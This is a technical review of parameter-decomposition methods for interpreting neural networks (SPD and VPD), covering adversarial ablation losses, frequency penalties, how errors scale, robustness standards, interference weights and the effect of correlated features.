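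### Predicting importance from the whole network

In SPD, a tiny separate network predicts each subcomponent's importance from one number, its inner activation. Bushnaq and colleagues already expected that other models would need more expressive networks for this. The inner activation alone isn't enough to predict whether later layers will use what the subcomponent writes. For GPT-2, Christensen and Smith gave each small network all the activations entering the matrix.

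VPD uses one transformer to compute the importances of all subcomponents. The transformer takes in the activations that enter all 24 matrices, which total 27,648 numbers per position, and outputs 38,912 importances. It has eight layers of width 2,048 and also combines information across positions. These dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model has.

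A predictor this powerful could do part of the language model's computation through its choice of which subcomponents to switch on. For instance, it could work out that the next word is "golf" and switch on one that writes "golf". Bushnaq and colleagues report that training on outputs computed with the importances themselves as masks would make near-perfect reconstruction trivial, and that this would not mean the decomposition had captured more of the model. VPD therefore uses that measure only for monitoring. Christensen and Smith did train on it, and gave its partial version the same weight as the one with random masks. Their predictors were far smaller, but they used only two sentences, which provide little that could contradict a shortcut.

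Another repair changes how we should interpret one of the toy results. To keep training from stalling, SPD let importances fall slightly below 0, so a mask could be slightly negative and reverse the sign of a subcomponent's contribution. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this caused instabilities, and VPD keeps all masks at 0 or above. The same correction removes most of the spurious splitting that SPD showed at high $\beta_3$. SPD's division of the compressed computation network's output matrix into roughly one piece per function came from that splitting, so the division was largely an artefact of the implementation.

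### Searching for the worst ablation

The main change concerns the random numbers $r$ in the masks. If the importances are right, the output should stay roughly the same for every choice of $r$, but random draws test this only on average. Bushnaq and colleagues say random masks were enough in many toy settings, but problems appeared when they tried larger models. In decompositions trained without an adversarial loss, they could find ablations of supposedly unimportant parts that made the output worse than random.

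VPD adds a loss that looks for such ablations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \max_{r}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D\bigl(f(x_b\,|\,W),\; f(x_b\,|\,W'(r))\bigr)$$

where $B$ is the number of texts in a batch. The search works by gradient ascent. It calculates how the error depends on each $r$, moves every $r$ a little in the direction that increases the error, and resets any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end. Training then changes the subcomponents and the importance predictor to bring the error down again. A subcomponent with importance 1 has a fixed mask, so the search can do damage only through parts that the predictor has marked as at least partly removable.

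A full search at every training step would take too much compute. VPD instead keeps a set of $r$ values throughout training and updates it three times per step while the texts change. For evaluation, the researchers start a fresh search on each batch and use a single $r$ per subcomponent for all its texts. They share the values because a search that could set $r$ separately for each text might keep the interference from inactive parts that pushes the output one way and delete the rest. Decompositions that the researchers consider valid would then fail the test. With shared values, the search has to find faults that recur across texts. The finished decomposition withstands short searches of this kind but not long ones.

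VPD also masks a random selection of matrices at each step. SPD's layerwise loss required a separate run of the network for every matrix, 24 in this case, whereas random selections need only one run and cover more varied ablations. This closely resembles Christensen and Smith's partial losses, which they had introduced to prevent shortcuts.

### Rank-one parts with several jobs

In language models, restricting subcomponents to rank one did not make them simple enough. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the inner activation was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Changing the activation's sign reverses the subcomponent's output, so the network can use the two signs for different purposes.

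A toy model could have exposed this. The pentagon's five directions include no exact opposites, but a network could store four features in a plane as two opposite pairs. The columns $w$ and $-w$ of one pair fit into a single rank-one piece with inner activation $x_1 - x_2$, which is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is. This piece is important whenever either feature is on, so it never adds more to the loss than two separate pieces would. None of SPD's losses would separate the two columns, even though the original test counts each column as its own mechanism.

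Bushnaq and colleagues take a larger example from a forum post, *Ping pong computation in superposition*, which describes how to build a network that contains many small circuits, exactly one of which runs on any input. The construction divides each layer's neurons into blocks. A circuit starts in one block, moves to a second block in the next layer, and then alternates between the two, while large negative biases silence all the other blocks. Each pair of blocks can have its own circuit, so a few blocks are enough for many circuits. In Bushnaq and colleagues' example, layers of width 21 hold 64 rank-one circuits.

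Take eight circuits that start in the same block. They all read from one direction $v$, and each writes to its own direction $u_j$. Added together, they give

$$\sum_{j=1}^{8} u_j v^\top = \Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{8} u_j\Bigr)v^\top$$

which is again a rank-one matrix. When one of the eight circuits runs, this merged piece also writes to seven wrong blocks, but the biases silence them and the output is correct. One merged piece is active where one separate piece would have been, so the importance penalty is the same for both. A decomposition could therefore contain eight pieces where the network has 64 circuits.

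VPD's frequency penalty breaks the tie. Let $s_c$ be the total importance of subcomponent $c$ over a batch of $B$ texts with $T$ positions each:

$$s_c = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|g_{b,t,c}|^p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l}\sum_{c} s_c\,\log_2(1+s_c)$$

The importance penalty is the same expression without the logarithm. Suppose each of the eight circuits runs at 100 positions. Before division by $BT$, the importance penalty is 800 whether the circuits are merged or separate. The frequency penalty is 800 × log₂ 801, about 7,700, if they are merged and 8 × 100 × log₂ 101, about 5,300, if they are separate, so training now favours separating them.

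Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial, but they also offer a justification based on storage. A piece stored with $b$ bits of precision is off by an amount proportional to $2^{-b}$. If each use then adds an output error of about $a\,2^{-nb}$, for some constants $a$ and $n$, keeping the total over $s$ uses below $\varepsilon$ requires

$$b > \tfrac{1}{n}\bigl(\log_2 s + \log_2(a/\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

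Pieces that the network uses often therefore need more bits. Counting those bits at each of a piece's $s$ uses gives a total that grows like $s\log_2 s$.

The penalty doesn't distinguish a merged piece from a single general mechanism. Suppose a network applies one rank-one operation to both French and English text, and the activations for the two languages lie in sufficiently separate directions. Splitting the operation into a French piece and an English piece would lower the penalty too, although the network has only one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident that the formula is the best choice, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

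### The full loss and the choice of settings

With the coefficients that Bushnaq and colleagues used for the 67M model, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPD}} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + 2\cdot10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{min}} + 10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + 10^{7}\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ uses random masks and $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ penalises the remainders. The VPD paper presents no toy-model results for this full set of losses, so the published comparisons with known mechanisms are still those for SPD.

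The coefficient of the importance penalty is still one of the most sensitive settings, and for a language model there is no known number of active parts to tune it against. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend tracking the error under adversarial masks and checking that the number of active subcomponents is well below the rank of the matrices, but these checks leave a wide range of acceptable answers.

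VPD also includes an automatic method for grouping subcomponents into full components. Like the rule Braun and colleagues outlined, it is based on description length. The researchers didn't tune its parameter $\alpha$ carefully and rarely used the groups, because single subcomponents were usually interpretable. In the deeper toy networks, however, a mechanism was a group of subcomponents spread over several matrices. Most of the analysis of the 67M model therefore concerns smaller units than the mechanisms SPD was meant to recover in its tests.

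## Size: small errors across thousands of components

A larger network takes more compute to decompose, and its size also makes the task itself harder. Removing a subcomponent with an importance of 0 should not affect the output, but in a trained network it usually has a small effect. These effects can add up to more in a language model, which has thousands of subcomponents, than in a toy model, which has at most a few hundred.

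### How the errors add up

An idealised example shows how quickly the total can grow. Suppose that $n$ subcomponents are unimportant on some input, and that removing any one of them completely shifts a particular output by the same small amount $\varepsilon$. Let $s_c$ be +1 if the shift is upwards and −1 if it is downwards, with both equally likely. The mask of an unimportant subcomponent is simply its number $r_c$, so the mask removes a fraction $1-r_c$ of it, and the total shift is

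$$E = \varepsilon\sum_{c=1}^{n} s_c\,(1-r_c)$$

When the $r_c$ are random, upward and downward shifts mostly cancel. The average of $(1-r_c)^2$ is 1/3, so the typical size of $E$ (its root mean square) is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$. An adversary can avoid the cancellation by removing every subcomponent with an upward shift and leaving the others in place. About half have an upward shift, so $E$ reaches about $\varepsilon n/2$.

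| Removable subcomponents | Random masks | Worst masks | Worst ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.7ε | 20ε | 5.5 |
| 9,767 | 57ε | 4,884ε | 86 |
| 1,000,000 | 577ε | 500,000ε | 866 |

The first row uses the size of the larger toy model of superposition, which has 40 features in ten dimensions. The second uses the size of the 67M model, where 9,972 subcomponents are in use somewhere but only about 205 at any one position. From the first row to the second, the typical error grows 16-fold and the worst error 244-fold. To keep the worst error within the same limit, each subcomponent's error would have to be 244 times smaller. This may partly explain why random masks were enough in many toy settings, since with 40 subcomponents the worst case is not very far from the average one.

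Unlike these, real subcomponents have effects that vary in size, and many pick up nothing from a given input and so have no effect. The signs of the effects need not be independent. Later layers can dampen or amplify a shift, and training tends to reduce it. An adversary can also use the remainders and the 28,940 subcomponents that dropped out of use. The example therefore explains why the gap between average and worst case widens with size, but the gap in a particular model has to be measured.

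### What the decomposition keeps

Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent of the 67M model as live if its average importance at the end of training is above one millionth. They count it as active at a position if its importance there is above 0.

| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | Live | Active per position | Active ÷ live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
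| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

With 2.1 per cent of its subcomponents active, the language model's decomposition is proportionally about as sparse as those of the toy models, where each feature is on 1 or 5 per cent of the time. But it has many more inactive subcomponents that can contribute small errors.

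Bushnaq and colleagues left out the remainders and measured the loss on held-out text to see how much of the model's ability the subcomponents retain. This loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, measured in nats. They also converted each loss into "pretraining compute recovered", the percentage of the way through training at which the original model had the same loss. A score of 10 per cent means the decomposed model predicts only as well as the original did a tenth of the way through training.

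| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, scaled by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

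The decomposition's error seems small by one measure and large by the other. Raising the loss from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the probability of the correct token by about 20 per cent (as a geometric average), which seems tolerable for a description that uses one live subcomponent in fifty. But the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12,000 of its 100,000 training steps, so the decomposition loses as much as the model gained in the other 88,000. Even this comparison is probably generous to the decomposition, because the learning rate was still high at step 12,000. A model trained for only 12,000 steps, with the learning rate lowered towards the end, would probably have done better than that checkpoint.

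Loss improves slowly late in training, so a small increase in loss is equivalent to removing a large share of the training compute. Even with every component at full strength, the decomposition raises the loss by 0.01 nats, to the level of a model trained with just over four fifths of the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other published figure, which is 10 per cent of the compute when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Their own figures are for a whole model, but they caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

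Random masks do less damage than deleting all unimportant components, as the idealised example predicts. Full deletion sets every $r_c$ to 0, which raises the typical shift from $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$ to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ and triples its square. For small shifts, the divergence from the original output should grow roughly with that square. The measured loss rises by 0.13 nats with random masks and 0.23 nats with full deletion, which is less than the predicted tripling.

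### What an attack can do

The random masks in these tests give no idea of the worst case. To look for it, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the adversarial search on 128 texts of 512 tokens each and measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the original model and the masked one:

| Search steps | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

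For comparison, random masks on a random selection of the matrices gave a divergence of 0.24. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would be roughly 8 nats from the original. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than this uniform model, because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. All of this damage comes from parts marked as at least partly removable.

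After 20 steps the damage is still limited, and Bushnaq and colleagues were surprised that text generated under such masks isn't complete nonsense. Training with an adversarial loss also improved results on gentler tests. A second decomposition, trained without that loss but with otherwise identical settings, did worse than the main one, especially at small $r$, where the masks remove unimportant subcomponents almost completely. So without adversarial training, even plain deletion would have produced worse results than those in the table of losses.

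### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every attack, so a divergence of 40 nats may not mean that the decomposition has failed. Their theoretical counterexample is a network that computes in superposition. Each circuit that is idle on an input adds a little interference to the output. The interference from different circuits is uncorrelated, so the total stays small and the network works. The idle circuits are intuitively unimportant, but an adversary free to tune its masks to one text could change an output by keeping only the interference that pushes it one way. If a decomposition had to survive every such attack, it would have to count the idle circuits as important on every input, and it would no longer give a short description of what the network is doing.

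This is the idealised example again, with the signs chosen to suit one input, which is why VPD's evaluation shares its masks across a batch. If the signs in the example were independent from text to text, masks shared by 128 texts could push their outputs in a common direction by only about 344ε on average, compared with 4,884ε for masks tuned to a single text. Damage that remains with shared masks is therefore more likely to come from a systematic fault, but it could also come from the search fitting those 128 texts, since it can adjust tens of thousands of values. Applying the masks to new texts would help to distinguish these causes, because only damage from a systematic fault should carry over.

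Too little robustness is a problem as well. Suppose a set of subcomponents $S_1$ explains the output on text $x_1$, and another set $S_2$ explains it on $x_2$. To combine the two explanations into one that covers both texts, the two sets together must still work on each:

$$f\Bigl(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Bigr)\approx f\Bigl(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Bigr)$$

and likewise for $x_2$. Here $\theta_i$ stands for the weights in subcomponent $i$. If the extra subcomponents from $S_2$ disturb the output on $x_1$, researchers can collect explanations of single texts for as long as they like without getting closer to an explanation of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this, mainly because nobody knows how much robustness is needed.

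They propose that a decomposition is good enough if it holds up under the ablations that people will actually make, on the texts they care about. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might delete the subcomponents that matter only in biological contexts. The edited model should behave as before on all other text. Such a deletion is very unlikely to match the interference on some unrelated input by chance, and if it did, only the output on that input would be affected. They concede that the idle circuits are somewhat involved in the computation, so leaving them out makes the description "*mostly* mechanistically faithful".

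The practical standard is reasonable for editing, but it weakens the argument for transfer. Resistance to arbitrary ablations distinguished real mechanisms from a lookup table with one component per training input. If partial resistance is enough and nobody can say how much, a decomposition could pass with a mix of real mechanisms and memorised answers. Bushnaq and colleagues list the lack of robustness as a limitation of the method rather than using the theoretical case to excuse it, and they suspect that substantially more robustness is achievable.

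They suggest directing the search towards combinations of subcomponents that are important on other texts in the batch. Combining explanations requires robustness to exactly these combinations, which are far fewer than those an unrestricted search can reach. They also suggest grouping subcomponents into full components during training. The current search can scale two pieces of one mechanism separately, even if no one would ever want to remove one without the other, so the test may be stricter than necessary.

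### Interference in a trained model

The theoretical case assumes that trained networks contain many small interactions that serve no purpose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looked for these interactions in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The transformer has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Its parts pass information to each other only through a list of 256 activations.

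They first trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents to stand in for the MLP layer. They then multiplied the matrices that write to the 256 activations by those that read from them. This gives the strength of the direct connection, called a virtual weight, between any two units (input tokens, positions, latents and output tokens). There are about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times as many as the model's parameters. Training can't set them all independently, so it can make one large as a side effect of getting others right.

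Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights for effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates how much the output probabilities change, for better or worse, when the weight is removed. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when it is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight can only make predictions worse, but other paths outweigh it so heavily that it hardly affects the output. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN".

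Many virtual weights could be removed with little effect on the loss. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective ones first, removing 45 per cent raised the loss by about 0.0001 nats, 70 per cent by 0.01 and 85 per cent by 0.07. Removing 99 per cent left roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, and performance suffered badly. The deletions followed a fixed order chosen to do little harm, so they don't show what an adversary could do with the same weights.

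What remains is still far from sparse. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average and 12.7 per cent had no effect. But Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, and 13.6 per cent provide 99 per cent. Even that 2.4 per cent is about 8 million weights, in a model with one layer. The researchers conclude that scoring these weights better won't produce a sparse model and that better units are needed. Some of their latents respond to several unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too.

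These figures are consistent with the 2.1 per cent found with VPD, because the two methods measure different things. A virtual weight counts as helpful if it lowers the loss on average over the training data, whereas VPD measures what the model needs at one position. A model can use a small part of itself at each position and still need nearly all of it across the data. The study is more of a problem for the idea that parts are either important or not. The effectiveness of virtual weights varies over ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between those that matter and those that don't. In the smallest toy model the gap was obvious, because the surplus subcomponents shrank to almost nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their subcomponents affect the output to varying degrees. They suggest replacing the single importance score with an adjustable cut-off, so that one decomposition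 could provide both short, rough descriptions and longer, more accurate ones.

### Beyond 67 million parameters

When the VPD researchers announced the method, they called it more or less ready for models that people care about. In their paper, however, they describe the 67M model as still small and predict that larger models will reveal unforeseen problems. Deeper models may need more search steps, and larger ones will probably need a bigger network to predict the importances.

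Few first-hand reports cover larger models, and none applies VPD to a whole model of that size. *SVD and VPD* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, describes a run on ten MLP matrices of a 13-billion-parameter model. The run stopped at step 11,800 of a planned 50,000 because of the cost. Of the five matrices with published figures, three had dropped from about 60 active subcomponents per token to between two and five, while the other two had risen from 59 to 93 and from 51 to 78.

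The dense matrices have simpler explanations than the blogger's, which is that fine-tuning changed those layers in a complicated way. Each matrix had a rank of 5,120 but only 128 subcomponents, which can cover at most 2.5 per cent of it. And according to Bushnaq and colleagues, the number of active subcomponents normally starts high and falls throughout training, so a run that ended less than a quarter of the way through can't establish that a matrix is dense. The experiment shows that researchers can run VPD on matrices of this size, but not that it finds the mechanisms in them.

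A different method of splitting weights has reached larger models, though mostly one matrix at a time. *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, a collection of published decompositions, includes single matrices from Qwen language models with up to 27 billion parameters. Decomposing one matrix of the largest model hardly changes the loss. Decomposing all 48 matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small changes it by 0.15. That figure comes from a harsher test, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* warns against comparing it with the others, so we can't use it to work out how errors grow with the number of matrices.

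Researchers can also make a model sparse by forcing most of its weights to zero during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that such models have much smaller circuits for particular tasks but perform worse, and that larger models reduce this trade-off. But keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still difficult. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication in which the circuits were small and readable but did not always match the model's computation.

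A commenter on the VPD announcement questioned whether transformers are sparse enough for this approach. The commenter argued that the method depends on parts that matter on few tokens, while the most important circuits are probably useful on many. One of the VPD researchers replied that the method can find a part in constant use. In the 67M model, two subcomponents account for a general tendency to attend to the previous token, and both are important at almost every position. The researcher conceded that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if all of them were in use at every position.

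Ablation can separate two mechanisms only if some inputs need one without the other. In the toy model with the added identity matrix, every input needed the whole of that matrix, so its two subcomponents had no individual meaning. In theory, a small difference in when the model uses two mechanisms is enough, because separating them would lower the training loss. The VPD researcher did not know whether the current method could in practice separate two circuits that are both active on a large share of tokens.

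## Independent features that are equally common

In the toy models, any two features are rarely active together, so many inputs contain one without the other. This is a result of how researchers generate the inputs, and text is very different. When features regularly occur together, the losses of SPD and VPD can favour parts that blend them, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

### How researchers generate the toy inputs

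The appendices of the APD and SPD papers give the same rule. In the toy models of superposition, each feature has a 5 per cent chance of being on, and its value is then drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In the compressed computation network and its deeper versions, the chance is 1 per cent and the value lies between −1 and 1. All other features are exactly 0. In symbols,

$$x_i = z_i\,u_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ is the magnitude. In the SPD experiments, Bushnaq and colleagues used the same distribution to train each network and to decompose it.

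This rule combines three properties:

- Independence: whether one feature is on gives no information about whether another is on.
- Equal frequency: every feature has the same probability $p$.
- Independent magnitudes: when two features are both on, the size of one gives no information about the size of the other.

Each of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. Two words may occur independently even though one is a thousand times as common as the other, and two properties may always occur together even though their strengths vary independently.

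None of the three assumptions holds when a language model processes text. About one English word in twenty is "the", while most words in a dictionary are thousands of times rarer. Features also tend to occur together, since a passage about a court case is likely to be formal and to mention lawyers. Their magnitudes are linked too, because the 67M model's normalisation step rescales each list of activations to a roughly fixed overall size. If one feature takes up more of that size, less is left for the others.

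The toy rule produces very clean evidence. With five features, 77 per cent of inputs are empty, and 90 per cent of the rest contain a single feature. With 40 features, most inputs contain at least two, but any given pair is on together in only 0.25 per cent of inputs. Each feature in the pair appears without the other in 4.75 per cent of inputs, 19 times as often as the two appear together. In the models where each feature has a 1 per cent chance of being on, the ratio is 99 to 1.

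Independence also made it easier to set APD's limit on active components. Braun and colleagues chose 1.28 per input so that hardly any batch would have more active features than the limit allowed. In a batch of 256 inputs with 100 independent features each, the number of active features is typically within 16 of 256, well below the limit of 328. If features tended to be active together, the number would vary much more and the limit would have to be higher.

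### Two features that occur together

The following derivation is not taken from the literature. Take a matrix $W$ that the network applies once, and two features, $a$ and $b$, whose columns $W_a$ and $W_b$ point in different directions. Let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the inputs on which only $a$ or only $b$ is on, with value 1. Leaving out all other features,

$$W = W_a e_a^\top + W_b e_b^\top$$

Suppose also that every contribution to the matrix's output matters later on, so a part is unimportant only if it contributes nothing. (The toy model of superposition uses $W$ a second time, transposed, which adds constraints that this example ignores.)

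Suppose first that $x_b$ always equals $r\,x_a$ for some fixed number $r$. The true columns then need two active parts whenever the features are on. But the same matrix can also be written as

$$W = (W_a + rW_b)\,e_a^\top + W_b\,(e_b - r\,e_a)^\top$$

The two extra terms cancel, so this split is just as faithful. Its second part reads $x_b - r\,x_a$, which is always zero, so the first part produces the whole output alone. The blended split needs only one active part instead of two, so both the importance penalty and VPD's frequency penalty favour it. Neither random masking nor an adversarial search reveals a fault, because the second part contributes nothing however it is scaled.

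This change would barely lower the direction score that Braun and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues used in the toy models. If $W_a$ and $W_b$ are neighbours in the pentagon and $r$ is 0.5, the blended direction lies 22° from $W_a$. The second part still contains $W_b$ exactly, so the score averages 0.96 over the two features.

If the features always occur together but their magnitudes vary independently, no fixed combination of the two magnitudes is always zero, so two parts are needed. Any two different reading directions in the plane of $e_a$ and $e_b$ will do, which leaves the parts as undetermined as those of the rank-50 output block in the compressed computation network. In practice, a network also tolerates small errors, and this can favour a wrong split. Suppose both magnitudes are uniform between 0 and 1, $W_a$ and $W_b$ have length 1 and are at right angles, and contributions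 smaller than 0.05 don't matter. Each true column is then negligible on 5 per cent of inputs, which adds up to 10 per cent. In the blended split with $r = 1$, the first part is negligible on 3.5 per cent of inputs. The second part reads the difference between the magnitudes and is negligible on 9.75 per cent. The total is 13.25 per cent, so the blended split needs slightly fewer parts per input on average.

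The true columns have a better chance once each feature sometimes appears alone. The table counts active parts over 10,000 inputs, with each feature on 500 times:

| How the features occur | Both on | Only a | Only b | Active parts, true columns | Active parts, blended split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, as in the toy models | 25 | 475 | 475 | 1,000 | 1,475 |
| Always together, fixed ratio | 500 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
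| Always together, varying ratio | 500 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mostly together, fixed ratio | 400 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Mostly together, varying ratio | 400 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

With a varying ratio, the true columns are optimal if each feature sometimes appears alone. (If $b$ never appears without $a$, as when $b$ is a special case of $a$, the direction assigned to $b$ remains undetermined.) With a fixed ratio, this isn't enough. There are then three kinds of input: $a$ alone, $b$ alone, and both together. Each rank-one part can be inactive on only one kind, and two parts can't be inactive on the same kind. In the optimal pair, one part is therefore inactive on the most common kind and the other on the second most common. Each true column is inactive when only the other feature appears, so the true columns are optimal only if the joint input is the rarest kind.

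Correlation therefore does the most harm when the magnitudes are also correlated. Even where the true columns use fewer active parts, the saving can be small. It is almost a third in the toy setting but only 9 per cent when the features mostly occur together with a varying ratio. Training noise or a little tolerance for error could outweigh a saving that small.

In the fourth row, the second part of the blended split has a positive inner activation when only $b$ is on and a negative one when only $a$ is on (for positive $r$). Correlated features could therefore produce sign-dependent subcomponents like those Bushnaq and colleagues saw in some VPD decompositions. In that case the frequency penalty would not help, because it is also lower for the blended split (about 6,000 versus 9,000 before scaling).

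### Whether a blended part is an error

If two features always occur in the same ratio, a single part for both is arguably correct. Braun and colleagues define minimality by the network's behaviour on its training distribution, and no input from that distribution could show that the network treats the features separately. But they also say that a decomposition should find one mechanism for cats and another for cars, and a mechanism for "cat or car" only if the network has dedicated machinery for it. By this second standard the single part is wrong, because the network in the example has a separate column for each feature.

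The two standards are less likely to conflict when researchers decompose a network on the data it was trained on. Suppose training pushes $W^\top W x$ to equal $x$ on inputs with a fixed ratio, leaving out the bias and the ReLU. Among all the exact solutions, those with the smallest weights have the form

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\;u\,(e_a + r\,e_b)^\top$$

where $u$ is any direction of length 1. Both columns now lie along $u$, so $W$ has rank one and a single part is correct by either standard. Training did favour small weights in both the toy models and the 67M model, through weight decay. A network that never sees two features apart therefore has little reason to keep separate machinery for them.

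The conflict is more serious when the decomposition uses narrower data than the network was trained on. Christensen and Smith's decomposition of GPT-2 small is an extreme case, since it used two sentences about athletes. "Tiger", "Woods" and "golf" always occurred together in that data, although each had appeared separately many times in GPT-2's training data. A part active at "Woods" could have blended several mechanisms without increasing any of the losses. The problem is much smaller for the 67M model, because its decomposition used the same dataset as the model's training and about a quarter as many tokens.

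Correlated training data can also change how a network arranges its features. Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that features that tend to occur together end up at right angles if there is room, while features that rarely occur together tend to end up in opposite directions. When two features point in opposite directions, one rank-one piece can hold both without raising the importance penalty. A network trained on correlated features could therefore be harder to decompose than the toy models, even if its features were all equally common.

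A blended part makes it hard to predict how a model will behave on data unlike those used to study it, which is one of Bushnaq and colleagues' complaints about transcoders and similar methods. If $a$ appears alone for the first time, the network writes $W_a x_a$, but the part predicts $(W_a + rW_b)\,x_a$. Adding the second part would correct the prediction, but the importance predictor was trained only on inputs where that part was useless. Editing the model is also harder, because removing a part can't delete just the machinery for $b$ if no part contains only that machinery.

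Merging at the later grouping stage is less harmful because the subcomponents stay intact. The description-length rule merges two equally common rank-one parts if $\alpha$ is below a limit that rises with their overlap, meaning how often one is important when the other is. For two independent features in the larger toy model of superposition, the limit is about 0.14, so almost any reasonable $\alpha$ keeps them apart. With 10,000 parts, the limit is 0.7 for an overlap of 10 per cent, 6.6 for 50 per cent and 60 for 90 per cent. Text probably contains pairs across this range. VPD's version of the rule also treats importance as on or off, with a default threshold of 0.01. It therefore can't distinguish features in a fixed ratio from features whose magnitudes vary independently, even though the two-feature example shows that this difference matters.

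### Common and rare features

Unequal frequency seems to be a smaller problem for SPD than correlation. Suppose a feature is on in a share $f$ of inputs. Ignoring it adds $f$ times the resulting error to the loss, and giving it a part adds $f$ times the penalty for one active part. Both amounts are proportional to $f$, so the best solution is the same for common and rare features.

The toy models offer some evidence that SPD can handle mechanisms with different frequencies. The network uses the added identity matrix on every non-empty input, which means 23 per cent of inputs in the smaller model and 87 per cent in the larger. It uses each column of $W$ on only 5 per cent. SPD recovered both matrices, so it can handle frequencies that differ by a factor of 17, as they do in the larger model, but in text the factor can easily be in the thousands.

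VPD's frequency penalty makes each use of a part more heavily penalized the more often the network needs that part. With the coefficients used for the 67M model, the penalty per use is about five times as large for a part needed at 10,000 positions per batch as for a part needed at only one. This creates an incentive to break up common mechanisms, or to mark them as less important than they are, that doesn't apply to rare ones. If all features were equally common, every correct part would have the same penalty per use, so the standard toy inputs would be a poor test of this effect.

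Rare features also give a decomposition method few examples to learn from. When Bushnaq and colleagues applied SPD to the toy models of superposition, each feature was on about 205 times in every batch and 8 million times over the run. A feature that occurs at one text position in a million would turn up about once in 30 batches during VPD's training, or 13,000 times in total. VPD's count of live subcomponents has a cut-off at about the same frequency. A subcomponent that is fully important at fewer than one position in a million counts as dead, so researchers who rely on the count could miss a real mechanism for a rare word.

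### Experiments on sparse autoencoders

Researchers have studied correlated and unequally common features mainly in sparse autoencoders. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that a sparse autoencoder blends correlated features when it has fewer latents than there are true features. They call this hedging, trace it to the reconstruction loss, and find that it gets worse as the autoencoder gets narrower. They studied it in toy models and in autoencoders trained on language models, where they consider it almost certain that features are correlated and outnumber the latents. They suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons sparse autoencoders do worse than methods trained on labelled examples.

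A small calculation shows how the blending comes about. Suppose the activations contain two features, with directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ at right angles and magnitudes of 1, but the autoencoder has a single latent, which is active exactly when the first feature is on. The bias supplies the average activation when the latent is off. The latent's output direction $d$ that minimises the squared error is then

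$$d = f_1 + \bigl[P(f_2\text{ on}\mid f_1\text{ on}) - P(f_2\text{ on}\mid f_1\text{ off})\bigr]\,f_2$$

For independent features, the bracket is zero and the latent learns $f_1$ exactly. If the second feature is on 60 per cent of the time when the first is on and 10 per cent of the time when it is off, the latent learns $f_1 + 0.5f_2$. The problem would therefore not appear in a toy test with independent features.

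The result has the same form as $W_a + rW_b$ in the two-feature example, but the cause is different. The autoencoder blends features because it has too few latents, so a wider one should help. The parameter example already has enough subcomponents for both true columns, but the penalty on importance gives the blend a lower loss, so adding more would not help. Hedging is therefore a reason for caution about toy tests in general, but it is not evidence that SPD or VPD fails in the same way.

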